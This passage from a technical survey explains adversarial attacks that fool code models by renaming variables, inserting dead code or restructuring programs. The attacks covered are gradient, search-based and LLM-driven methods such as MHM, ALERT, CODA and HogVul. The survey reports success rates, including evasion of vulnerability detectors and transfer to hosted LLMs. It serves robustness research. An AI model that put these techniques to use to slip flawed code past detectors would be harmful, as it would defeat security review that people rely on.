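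They call each place that an attacker can change a site. A site may be a variable, parameter, object field or true/false value already in the code, or a slot for a new print statement or piece of dead code. The rewritten program is

```
P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u
```

P is the original program, written as a list of one-hot vectors. The number z_i is 1 if the attacker edits position i and 0 otherwise, and u_i is the one-hot vector of the new token at that position. If a variable occurs several times, the attacker changes all its positions together. The attacker may edit at most k sites.

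With 20 sites, 10,000 possible tokens and five edits, there are about 10²⁴ combinations, too many to try. Srikant and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values, so that a site can be 30% edited (z) and its new token can be 60% `world` and 40% `set` (u). Both variables then have gradients. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves them to the nearest values that respect the limits, a procedure called projected gradient descent. At the end, it treats the fractions as probabilities and samples a real edit from them.

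Updating z and u together tended to get stuck at poor solutions. With five edits, it worked better to alternate between improving the sites with the tokens fixed and improving the tokens with the sites fixed. Tiny changes in u could also change the loss abruptly, so Srikant and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten slightly shifted copies of u.

They tested the attack on a seq2seq model that predicts function names, using 2,800 Python functions that the model had named correctly. They define attack success rate as the share of correct words in the predicted names that the attack makes wrong, which differs from the usual definition.

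| Attack on Python functions | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random site, gradient-chosen token (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Optimized site and token, taking turns | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

The headline 52% improvement reported by Srikant and colleagues is the relative gain over Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack for one edit on Python, from 19.9% to 30.3%. On Java, the gain was 27%. Srikant and colleagues did not run DAMP as originally published. For one edit on Python, choosing the site well added only about three percentage points, while smoothing added seven. The evidence is therefore stronger for smoothing than for site selection, the idea behind the paper's formula.

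Some of the rewrites add print statements, which do not strictly preserve behaviour. When Srikant and colleagues left these out, the one-edit success rates were 26.5% for their attack and 16.4% for the older one, so their attack still did better. They also report that random edits changed no predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the 66% success rate of random names against code2vec, even allowing for the different model and the several tries that each random attack had there.

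### Where gradients stop helping

Smoothing and repeated steps reduce the error of the linear estimate but do not remove it. Yefet and colleagues do not guarantee that the search will find a suitable name, or that one exists. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) notes that the gradient method works when the replacement is a single value, such as a name, but not when it is a whole structure, such as a sequence of statements. Srikant and colleagues avoid this limit by inserting fixed templates and optimizing only the token inside.

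The gradient is harder to use when a model splits names into pieces. Code2vec has one embedding for each whole name, so the largest entry in v′ corresponds to a complete name. CodeBERT and its successors split names, so the gradient ranks individual pieces, scoring each as if the others stayed the same. Some tokenizers also join part of a name to neighbouring characters. *Vulnerable Code Search* gives an example from OASIS, a code search model, where the variable `query` appears once in a token with an opening bracket and once in a token with a space. An attack must change the name in both tokens consistently, or it breaks the program.

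The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* adds up the gradient over all occurrences of a piece within a name. It considers only replacements that keep the attached characters and uses a matching algorithm so that two variables never receive the same name. Without further limits, the search can return names like `getToElasticsearchgpu`, so the attack also requires replacements to keep the original's pattern of underscores or capital letters.

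The most serious limit is that hosted models don't provide gradients. The attacker has to compute the names on a surrogate, usually a small open model, and hope that the rewritten code also causes errors in the hosted one. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues found little sign that this works between models trained on the same data. Later attacks transferred better. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran Srikant and colleagues' attack on a seq2seq model with 48 million weights and gave the rewritten functions to much larger models. GPT-4 misnamed 21% of the functions that it had named correctly before, and Claude 2 misnamed 23%. The rate for the small model was 45%. The paper did not compare the attack with random rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the gradients.

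The 2026 work still uses the one-hot gradient step and a surrogate. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* optimizes strings on a 14-billion-parameter open model and reuses them against other detectors. *Vulnerable Code Search* computes its names on CodeT5+, a model with 110 million weights, and compares them with DAMP. Both methods were used to make irrelevant code look similar to a search query, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. DAMP, run on OASIS itself, raised the similarity by 10.5 points. The names from CodeT5+ raised it by 18.7 points on OASIS and took 47 minutes to compute, compared with 81 for DAMP. However, DAMP was built for classifiers, and the researchers had to adapt it to search.

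That newer attack also favours pieces that resemble words in the query. On CodeT5+, which supplied the gradients, the full attack raised similarity by 38.9 points, and removing either the gradient or the query words lowered the gain to 30.9. On Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger, removing the gradient lowered the gain from 39.3 to 35.4 points, but removing the query words lowered it to 22.7. So most of what carried over to the larger model was word overlap, which an attacker can exploit without gradients.

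Gradients from the small model still helped against hosted large language models. GPT-5.4-mini had to pick the Python function that matched a description from a set of candidates, two of which the attack had altered. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 81% under the full attack and to 87% when the attack used no gradients. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 95% to 79% under the full attack and to 88% without gradients.

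## Finding names by querying the model

An attacker who can't see a model's gradients can rename an identifier, submit the program again and compare the model's two answers. The difficulty is the number of possible renamings. A function with five variables and 30 candidate names for each has 31⁵ − 1, or about 28.6 million, renamed versions. Black-box attacks therefore differ mainly in which names they try, which variable they change first, and how they move from one combination of names to the next.

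Most of these attacks search for names that lower M(x)[y], the victim model's confidence in the correct answer y for program x, until the model gives another label higher confidence.

### MHM: random names, accepted or rejected

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, treated the attack as a sampling problem. They wanted to draw renamed programs at random, giving each valid program x a weight of 1 − M(x)[y], so that programs the victim is less sure about come up more often. Nobody can list all the programs to draw from. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from physics simulations of the 1950s, gets around this by taking random steps and refusing some of them. The attack, MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), works as follows:

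1. List the variables and functions that the program defines, and pick one of them, s, at random.
2. Draw a set of names from the vocabulary, leaving out those the program already defines, and pick one of them, t, at random.
3. Rename s to t throughout, which gives x′, and query the victim.
4. Compute the acceptance rate α = min(1, (1 − M(x′)[y]) / (1 − M(x)[y])).
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below α, continue from x′. Otherwise stay at x.
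6. If the search moved to x′ and the victim's answer is now wrong, record x′ as an adversarial example. Repeat from step 1 up to a fixed number of rounds.

The full Metropolis-Hastings formula also includes the probabilities of proposing each step and its reverse. MHM picks uniformly among variables and among names, so these terms roughly cancel.

If a new name lowers the confidence from 90% to 80%, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always accepts it. If a name raises the confidence from 80% to 90%, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts it half the time. These backward steps let the search leave a dead end.

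Zhang, Li and colleagues used MHM to attack two models that read a C or C++ contest solution and identify which of 104 problems it solves. They tested each model on 1,000 programs it had classified correctly. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order. It succeeded on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads the program's syntax tree, even though ASTNN was more accurate on ordinary code (98.2% against 92.9%). In one example, MHM renamed `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters, to `maxindex`. The old name indicated which problem the program solved. They also tested an attack designed for English text, which replaces words without regard to syntax. It misled the LSTM on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of those programs were valid code.

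### ALERT: names from a language model

MHM treats all names alike, so many of its replacement names look out of place. ALERT instead takes names from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens.

For each occurrence of a variable, the masked model uses the surrounding code to propose replacements for the pieces of its name, giving 60 candidates. ALERT puts each candidate into the program and has the model compute the vectors of the new pieces in context. It joins these into one vector and compares it with the vector of the original name by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It keeps the 30 most similar candidates. ALERT then pools the candidates from all occurrences and removes duplicates, keywords and invalid names. A variable that occurs often can still end up with more than 30 candidates.

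Yang and colleagues attacked each victim using predictions from the pre-trained model it was built on, with CodeBERT against fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT against fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT. An attacker would have to know or guess which model that was, so the attack isn't entirely black-box.

To decide which variable to change first, ALERT hides one occurrence at a time behind an "unknown" token and records how much confidence the victim loses:

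```
IS(i)  = M(x)[y] − M(x with occurrence i hidden)[y]
OIS(v) = sum of IS(i) over all occurrences i of variable v
```

IS is the importance score of one occurrence of a variable, and OIS is the variable's overall importance score, the sum of its IS values. A variable that matters little in any one place can therefore still rank high if it occurs many times. Computing OIS takes one query per occurrence. Yang and colleagues compare OIS to the gradient in a white-box attack, since both indicate where a change will have the most effect.

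The greedy pass comes next:

1. Sort the variables by OIS, highest first.
2. Take the next variable and try each of its candidates in the current program, with one query for each.
3. If a candidate makes the victim's answer wrong, stop and return that program.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that gives the lowest M(x′)[y], and return to step 2.
5. If no variables are left, the greedy pass has failed.

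The weakness is in step 4, where greedy search never reconsiders a name it has chosen, although the best name for one variable may depend on the names of the others. When the greedy pass fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions and produces new ones from them. Each solution is a list of pairs, such as ⟨a : x, b : y⟩ for "rename a to x and b to y".

1. Start with one solution per variable. Each renames only that variable, to the best name greedy search found for it.
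2. Create 64 children. With probability 0.7, make a child by crossover: cut two solutions at the same random position and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Otherwise make it by mutation: take one solution and give a random variable a random candidate name.
3. Query the victim on each child and compute its fitness, M(x)[y] − M(x′)[y], where x is the original program.
4. Put parents and children together and keep the fittest, as many as there are variables.
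5. Repeat from step 2 for 10 rounds, or for five times the number of variables if that is more. Return the fittest solution.

With three variables this means 15 rounds and up to 960 queries. With ten variables it means up to 3,200.

### An example where greedy search stalls

In this invented example, a defect detector correctly labels a C function as flawed with 90% confidence. The function has three variables, `len`, `ptr` and `idx`, each with two candidate names.

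The variable `len` occurs three times, and hiding the occurrences one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, so its OIS is 0.20. The OIS is 0.10 for `ptr` and 0.04 for `idx`, so greedy search starts with `len`. There are only two labels, so the attack succeeds when the confidence in "flawed" drops below 0.5.

| Step | `len` | `ptr` | `idx` | Confidence in "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
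| Greedy, first variable | `size` | | | 0.70 (kept) |
| | `count` | | | 0.78 |
| Greedy, second variable | `size` | `node` | | 0.66 |
| | `size` | `cur` | | 0.62 (kept) |
| Greedy, third variable | `size` | `cur` | `pos` | 0.58 (kept) |
| | `size` | `cur` | `key` | 0.60 |
| Genetic, starting population | `size` | | | 0.70 |
| | | `cur` | | 0.84 |
| | | | `pos` | 0.87 |
| Genetic, round 1, crossover | `size` | `cur` | | 0.62 |
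| | `size` | | `pos` | 0.67 |
| Genetic, round 2, crossover | `size` | `cur` | `pos` | 0.58 |
| Genetic, round 3, mutation | `count` | `cur` | `pos` | 0.45 |

Greedy search tries six of the 26 possible renamed versions and fails, running out of variables at 0.58. It drops `count` at the start because `size` does better alone, so it never tries `count` with `cur` and `pos`.

In round 2, crossover leads the genetic algorithm back to the same dead end. In round 3, a mutation changes `size` to `count`, which flips the detector's answer. A mutation of the dead-end solution has a one in six chance of making this change, since it must pick `len` out of three variables and `count` out of two names. With 30 candidate names per variable, the chance would be one in 90, and breeding 64 children a round would become useful.

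MHM could also escape. From `size`, where confidence is 0.70, it would accept a move to `count` with probability 0.22/0.30, or about 73%.

### ALERT's original results

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT models fine-tuned for defect detection, clone detection and authorship attribution (identifying the programmer who wrote a Python contest solution). They restricted MHM to ALERT's candidate names, so the comparison is between search methods. The table shows attack success rates.

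| Victim and task | MHM, same candidates | Greedy pass only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, defect detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, defect detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

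Most of the gain over MHM comes from the greedy pass, which used 83% fewer queries. The genetic algorithm added between 1 and 15 percentage points, and ALERT still used about half as many queries as MHM when it was included. The authorship figures are the least certain because the test set has only 132 programs, so each program changes the rate by almost a percentage point.

Restricting MHM to ALERT's candidates lowered MHM's success rate considerably. When Du and colleagues compared five attacks and let MHM choose from its own vocabulary, it had the highest average success rate, well ahead of ALERT. However, its names were less natural than ALERT's, and Yang and colleagues also found this in a user study.

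### ACCENT and WIR-Random

ACCENT, the attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, targets models that describe code in English. It collects the identifiers from a whole data set and trains word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. For each identifier in a program, it finds the five nearest names that the program doesn't already use and picks the one that most worsens the generated comment. It changes single-letter names to another random letter instead. ACCENT then ranks the identifiers by how much their replacements worsen the comment and how closely they relate to the whole program, and replaces the top few.

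ACCENT chooses each new name separately, by its effect on the original program, so it needs few queries but can't find names that work only in combination. In one example it renamed the method `remove` to `delete` and the variable `index` to `index1`, and the model's description changed from removing a member to "deletes a refresh from the specified name". ACCENT considers only near neighbours of the original names because a more distant name could justify a new description. For example, if an attack renamed `avg_velocity(distance, time)` to `density(mass, volume)`, the body would still divide one number by the other, but the model would be right to describe it differently.

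WIR-Random is simpler still. It ranks identifiers by how much the victim model's confidence drops when each one is replaced with "unknown" (WIR stands for word importance rank), then tries random names for each identifier in that order. Its ranking resembles ALERT's and its candidate names resemble MHM's. In Du and colleagues' runs, ACCENT made about 160 queries per program and WIR-Random about 213, compared with roughly 1,600 for MHM and 1,900 for ALERT.

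### RNNS: searching among real names

ALERT keeps few candidate names because it has to test each one on the victim model. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNNS, an attack designed to search a much larger pool without many more queries. RNNS collects variable names from public code and uses a separate encoder to give each one a vector, E(name). It then uses past queries to predict which part of the pool to try next.

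RNNS ranks variables by uncertainty. It replaces a variable with each of 16 fixed short names and measures how much the victim's confidence in each label varies. The variable with the highest average variance goes first. For each variable, the search runs up to six rounds:

```
Δe   = E(current best name) − E(previous best name)
Δs   = (1 − α) · Δs + α · Δe        with α = 0.2
seed = E(current best name) + Δs
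```

Δs is a running average of the direction of recent improvements, which the attack uses in place of a gradient. It starts at zero, so the attack first searches names close to the original. If one of them lowers the confidence, the attack searches a little further in the same direction in the next round. Each round queries the victim on the 60 names nearest to the seed. These must also have a cosine similarity to the original name above 0.85 and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters.

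RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT and MHM against all 18 victims (three models, each fine-tuned on six tasks), and it used the fewest queries against eight of them. The largest gap in success rate was against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, where RNNS succeeded on 41% of programs and the other two on about 10%. RNNS also often made smaller changes. In a Java program where it only had to rename `b` to `h`, ALERT changed two variables and MHM changed nearly all of them. Removing the limits on similarity and length raised RNNS's success rate by 2 to 18 points, depending on the victim.

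Like greedy search, RNNS never goes back to an earlier name. It also does badly at targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. These succeeded only 6.4% of the time against the CodeBERT authorship model, which has 66 labels.

### BeamAttack: the statement decides the order

Du and colleagues tested whether a variable's position in a program affects an attack's success. They attacked CodeBERT with MHM, changing at most three names, all from one type of statement. In clone detection, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with names in `for` statements and 11% with names in `return` statements. In defect detection, names in `if` statements gave the highest success rate, 21%. In summarization, changing the method's name and parameters succeeded 89% of the time, and the rate for every other position was below 36%.

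BeamAttack uses these results to decide which variables to try first. It groups them by statement type and starts with the most promising group. It keeps the best k programs rather than one, with k between two and five depending on the task. At each step, for every kept program and every variable in the group, it gets 30 fresh candidates from CodeBERT and applies the one that lowers the confidence most. It then keeps the k best of the old and new programs. It moves to the next group when nothing improves or it reaches a step limit. Finally, it goes once more through the variables it has already renamed. In the example with `len`, this last pass would try `count` again with `cur` and `pos` in place, and succeed.

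BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 tests (three models, three tasks and two data sets per task), and it made 12% fewer queries on average. Against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, BeamAttack succeeded 22.4% of the time and ALERT 14.5%, but on Juliet, the collection of artificial flaws, neither got much above 1%. Half of the tests favour BeamAttack because they use the data sets from which Du and colleagues worked out the order of statements, but its success rate was also higher on the three new data sets.

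### Recombining the parts

Each of these papers changes several parts at once, so it is hard to tell which part produced the gain. Wen and colleagues took the attacks apart and recombined them against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. They used defect detection, clone detection, authorship attribution and a task in which the model says which contest problem a Java program solves. They compared three types of candidate names and seven searches, and, with beam search only, several ways of ranking the variables. (The abstract counts six rankings, and the results cover five.)

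The first type of candidate is ALERT's. The second, which Wen and colleagues call code-based, uses the same masked model but ranks names by how little the renaming changes the whole program's vector. The third is random strings such as `IXSfZ`. Two of the searches are new here. PWVS is greedy search that recalculates each variable's importance after every change, and CodeAttack is greedy search with limits on how much of the program may change. The table shows success rates averaged over all models and tasks.

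| Search | ALERT's candidates | Code-based candidates | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 49.3% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Beam search | 46.1% | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| PWVS | 46.1% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
| CodeAttack | 46.0% | 50.4% | 23.6% |
| RNNS | 45.8% | 51.7% | 45.6% |
| Greedy search | 45.1% | 51.0% | 45.7% |
| MHM | 38.0% | 37.2% | 45.6% |

The genetic algorithm does best in every column, but it uses about six times as many queries as greedy search when both use ALERT's candidates. Wen and colleagues report tens of thousands of queries for a greedy search, far more than other papers do, so only the ratios are useful. RNNS does no better than the others here, although it beat ALERT everywhere in its own paper. Wen and colleagues gave it the same short candidate lists as the other methods, which suggests that its large pool of real names accounted for much of its earlier lead.

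Code-based candidates beat ALERT's with nearly every search method, usually by about six points. Wen and colleagues credit the similarity measure, but they kept 90 code-based names per variable and only 30 of ALERT's, so the longer list may explain part of the gain. On clone detection, however, ALERT's names did better. With the genetic algorithm, they succeeded 16.8% of the time there, compared with 5.6% for random strings.

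The order in which the search tried variables had little effect on its success rate. With ALERT's candidates, beam search succeeded 45.9% of the time in random order and 46.1% with ALERT's ranking. The best ranking, which tests replacement names again after every change, reached 47.4% but needed more than three times as many queries. The small effect makes sense because the search gets to every variable anyway, so the order mainly affects how soon it succeeds.

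Wen and colleagues also combined searches in pairs, counting an attack as successful if either search succeeded. The best pair, RNNS with the genetic algorithm on code-based names, had an average success rate of 61.4%, compared with 47.8% for ALERT. The largest gain over ALERT, 22.57 percentage points, was on authorship (74.64% against 52.07%). About half of that gain comes from the names, because ALERT rises to 63.44% when it uses code-based candidates. Some of the rest comes from having two attempts at each program.

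In these runs ALERT did slightly worse than its own genetic algorithm alone (47.8% against 49.3%). On authorship and contest problems, its genetic step added nothing to the greedy pass, whereas Yang and colleagues had found gains of 5 and 15 points on authorship. A likely reason is that ALERT starts its population from the names that greedy search chose, which may keep it stuck near the same unsuccessful choices.

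MHM, the weakest search in the first two columns, often fooled the models on programs where the other searches failed. On defect detection, MHM with beam search and code-based names had the highest rate of any pair, at 85.2%.

### What a search needs from the victim

All these searches except ACCENT depend on the victim's confidences. If the victim returns only a label, M(x)[y] is 1 while the answer is right and 0 once it is wrong. MHM's acceptance rate is then 0/0 until the first success. ALERT's fitness is zero for every failed solution, and its importance scores are zero unless hiding a single occurrence of a name flips the answer. These searches then try names at random until one works. ACCENT can choose names using the generated text, but it needs a correct description to compare that text with.

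In Wen and colleagues' experiments, random strings chosen without guidance succeeded 26% of the time. Greedy search over random strings succeeded 46% of the time but made about seven times as many queries.

These attacks are harder to run on hosted models. If a model gives no confidence score, an attacker could estimate one by asking the same question 20 times and counting the answers, but this would raise ALERT's 1,900 queries per program to about 39,000. Yang and colleagues point out that so many queries are expensive and may look suspicious. Du and colleagues expect them to become unaffordable as more models are closed and charge for use.

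The remaining option is to search on a surrogate model, as gradient attacks do. Wen and colleagues began by testing this among their three small models. Between a quarter and a third of the adversarial examples found on one model also fooled another. MHM's examples transferred most often, at 33%, but MHM found fewer of them, and every attack fooled the second model on about 15% of the original programs.

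They then tried GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each attack and each small model, they took ten successful authorship examples and asked GPT-3.5 whether two pieces of code had the same author. Examples from the genetic algorithm with code-based names misled it 42% of the time on average, and those from ALERT 7% of the time. Ten examples are too few to rank the attacks, and the task differed from the one the small models had learned, which was to pick one author out of 66. The result shows that some renamings carry over to a larger model, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, or of whether they would mislead models newer than GPT-3.5.

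## Changing program structure as well as names

Renaming leaves a program's loops, branches and statement order unchanged. An attack that also rewrites statements can change model answers that renaming alone cannot, but it has far more versions to search. The five-variable function in the previous section has about 28.6 million renamed versions. If it also has four loops or branches that can each take two forms, and five places where the attack can insert one of ten dead statements or none, the total is about 74 trillion.

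Structural rewrites are also slower to produce. Renaming a variable only requires finding its occurrences, but turning a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements requires a parser and a rule for that construct, or a call to a language model. Structural rewrites also break programs more often. In Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, a language model restructures the code before renaming anything, and a cautious automatic audit then checks the result. The audit passed 99.6% of renamings, 98.7% of dead-code insertions and 97.9% of reorderings, but only 92.6% of rewritten loops and branches. It found definite errors in 1.8% of the rewritten loops and branches and was inconclusive for another 5.5%.

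### Dead code: CARROT and DIP

CARROT, from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), renames identifiers and inserts dead code. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes it as a hill-climbing search, which moves step by step to better solutions. Gradients and changes in the target model's predictions guide the search, so the attacker needs the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that CARROT's dead code follows hand-made patterns such as `while(false)` and `if(false)`.

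DIP, introduced in *DIP* (2023), borrows its dead code from real programs. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes the steps. The pre-trained CodeBERT first estimates where in the program an insertion would do most damage. DIP then collects candidate snippets from other programs, picks the statement that disturbs the original least, and wraps it in an unused variable at the chosen place. An example from a later paper shows the result in a C function:

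```c
string m_2 = "if (unlikely(err)) m->count = 0;";
```

The borrowed statement is inside a piece of text, so it never runs, but the victim model still processes its tokens. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) classes DIP as a decision-based attack, which needs only the victim's label, not a confidence score. The *DIP* paper reports that the rewritten programs compile. This line would not compile in plain C, which has no built-in type called `string`, although the later researchers may have run the attack incorrectly.

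### CODA: moving towards a program with another label

Tian and colleagues' own attack, CODA, starts from programs that the victim labels differently. Such a program already gets a different answer, but it also does something different. CODA makes the input look more like it using only edits that should preserve behaviour:

1. Find the label to which the victim gives its second-highest confidence, and sample 256 training programs that have this label.
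2. Replace all identifiers with a placeholder, so that only structure counts, and keep the 64 programs most similar to the input. These are the reference programs.
3. Apply 20 structural rules, which cover loops, branches, arithmetic and constants. If the old form occurs n_b times in the reference programs and the new form n_a times, make each possible change with probability n_a/(n_a + n_b). Do this 64 times and keep the version closest to the reference programs.
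4. Pair the input's identifiers with names from the reference programs. Apply the pairs in order of similarity, and query the victim after each one until its answer flips or the pairs run out.

For example, if the reference programs contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, each `for` loop in the input becomes a `while` loop with probability 0.75.

One of Tian and colleagues' examples is a bubble sort, which the victim labelled `sort` with 96.52% confidence. The main part, slightly tidied, is:

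```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (j = 0; j < n - i - 1; j++)
        if (a[j] > a[j + 1]) {
            k = a[j]; a[j] = a[j + 1]; a[j + 1] = k;
        }
```

The reference program checks for palindromes, using `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. CODA's version still sorts:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < len) {
    j = 0;
    while (j < len - i - 1) {
        if (t[j] > t[j + 1]) {
            k = t[j]; t[j] = t[j + 1]; t[j + 1] = k;
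        }
        j = j + 1;
    }
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The victim labelled this `palindrome` with 90.88% confidence. CARROT and ALERT both failed on the same program.

Step 4 checks only whether the answer has changed, so CODA needs confidence scores just once, to find the label with the second-highest score. Tian and colleagues tested it on 15 research models, made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 for each of five classification tasks. The table shows average attack success rates.

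| Victim | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 42.94% | 38.48% | 73.04% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.88% | 46.69% | 73.62% |
| CodeT5 | 33.91% | 40.99% | 70.96% |

Overall, CODA found 88.05% more faults than CARROT and 72.51% more than ALERT, where a fault is a program for which the attack changes the model's answer. These relative gains equal about 34 and 30 percentage points. The preprint, which covers ten models, gives 79.25% and 72.20%. Although CODA searches a larger space, it was also the fastest, taking 197 hours for all 15 models, compared with 291 for CARROT and 375 for ALERT.

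The comparison has some weak points. ALERT's success rates against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, clone detection and authorship match those in ALERT's own paper to two decimal places. Tian and colleagues say they averaged ten runs, but they probably copied these six figures. CODA takes its reference programs from the victims' training data, which an outside attacker might not have. The choice of reference programs matters a great deal. When Tian and colleagues picked them at random, the success rate fell to between 27% and 31%.

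### HogVul: switching between names and structure

CODA changes a program's structure once, then its names. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks defect detectors by alternating between the two kinds of change.

Names are the job of particle swarm optimization, a method from 1995 in which a group of candidate solutions moves through the search space together. Each candidate, or particle, is a full set of renamings for the program. HogVul uses 20 particles for up to 20 rounds. Some start with names similar to the originals and the rest with random ones. In each round, HogVul computes a velocity for every variable in every particle:

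```
V′ = ω · V + C1 · (own best − X) + C2 · (group best − X)
```

X is the variable's current name and V is its last velocity. "Own best" is the name in the best set of renamings that this particle has found, and "group best" is the name in the best set found by any particle. The weight ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6 over the run, which makes the early search wider. C1 falls from 1.3 to 0.6 while C2 rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so a particle's moves depend more on its own history at first and more on the group's later.

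The chance of changing the variable's name is 1/(1 + e^−V′), which is 50% when the velocity V′ is 0 and 88% when it is 2. Yang, He and colleagues do not explain how to subtract one name from another. Presumably the difference records only whether the names match. In their example, one particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes`, and another has renamed it to `total_read`, which lowers the victim model's confidence more. The first particle then becomes more likely to switch to `total_read`.

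The second channel rewrites the program's structure, for example by exchanging `for` and `while` loops, nesting `else if` chains, or replacing `switch` statements. It counts the types of structure in the program and picks one at random, with control flow such as loops and branches weighted 1.8 times as heavily. It then makes the change at the point where hiding the code lowers the victim model's confidence most.

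The attack switches channel after two consecutive rounds that fail to lower the victim's confidence. The other channel then starts from the best program found so far and keeps its new names. For example, after the attack has renamed `copied` to `total_read`, the structural channel can change `while (1)` to `for (;;)`.

Yang, He and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT, which only renames, and DIP, which only inserts dead code. Besides Devign, they used DiverseVul and BigVul, two larger collections of C and C++ functions from real projects.

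| Data set | Victim | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | CodeT5 | 81.51% | 53.05% | 97.28% |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 78.35% | 59.75% | 89.71% |
| Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 79.02% | 49.45% | 91.60% |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 59.98% | 74.53% | 96.50% |
| DiverseVul | CodeBERT | 44.89% | 67.68% | 80.61% |
| DiverseVul | GraphCodeBERT | 46.15% | 59.59% | 81.73% |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 48.14% | 72.32% | 84.76% |
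| BigVul | CodeBERT | 56.02% | 67.65% | 75.29% |
| BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 56.06% | 56.00% | 90.00% |

HogVul's headline gain of 26.05% is in percentage points and is the mean of its reported gains over ALERT (26.37) and DIP (25.72). The paper's table gives 25.27 for DIP, so two digits seem to have been swapped, and the mean should be about 25.8. In relative terms, HogVul succeeded about 43% more often than ALERT and 41% more often than DIP.

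HogVul's lead in success rate is smaller against attacks that combine more than one kind of change. An appendix to the preprint of *HogVul* (2026) reports average success rates on Devign of 92.22% for HogVul and 88.27% for CODA. SLODA, a 2025 attack that works on whole statements, did better than HogVul against CodeBERT, with a success rate of 91.52% compared with 87.79%. HogVul has a larger advantage over ALERT and DIP in how few queries it uses. With a total of 30,000 queries on Devign, HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88% of them, while ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66%, and DIP attacked 135 and succeeded on 71%.

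Yang, He and colleagues tested the initial choice of names, the swarm and the structural channel separately and in combination. Each part did worse alone than with another, and all three together did best, with 97.28% against CodeT5. The results for the other combinations appear only in charts. The text also discusses the names-only setup as if it were the one without names, so the experiment does not show which channel matters more.

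The evidence for the swarm search itself is also thin. Yang, He and colleagues compared it with MHM, greedy search and a genetic algorithm by measuring how tightly the solutions cluster. This shows that the search converges, but not that it succeeds more often. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, most searches had similar success rates when given the same candidate names.

### Rewrites written by a language model

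CODA and HogVul choose from fixed rewriting programs. In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the code. They wrote 19 rules in four groups, covering control statements, nesting depth, identifiers and types, and operators. One rule wraps a statement in `if(1)`, and another adds redundant brackets. AdvCodeGen parses a flawed function, picks a rule at random from those that apply to a block, and puts it in a prompt with an example and an instruction to keep all unit tests passing. If the new code parses, AdvCodeGen submits it to the detector. Each function goes through up to four rounds of rewriting. The attack succeeds when the detector labels the flawed function clean, so it needs no confidence scores.

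Jung and colleagues attacked six fine-tuned research models, the largest of which were StarCoder2 (three billion weights) and CodeGen2.5 (two billion). As a baseline, they asked the language model used in the attack to rewrite the code, without giving it rules or mentioning an attack.

| Victim | BigVul, plain request | BigVul, AdvCodeGen | Devign, plain request | Devign, AdvCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
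| CodeT5 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 22.9% | 44.2% |
| CodeBERT | 48.4% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 18.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 13.1% | 14.4% | 30.0% | 36.3% |
| UniXcoder | 49.3% | 72.1% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| StarCoder2 | 55.6% | 81.5% | 40.4% | 52.9% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 49.7% | 65.9% | 28.5% | 60.3% |

The headline figure of 81.5% is the best of the 12 results, and the average is 51.18%. Another table in the paper gives 29.15% for CodeBERT on Devign, but the average is consistent with the lower figure. Telling the language model to evade a detector, still without rules, worked slightly worse than the plain request, averaging 30% against 34%.

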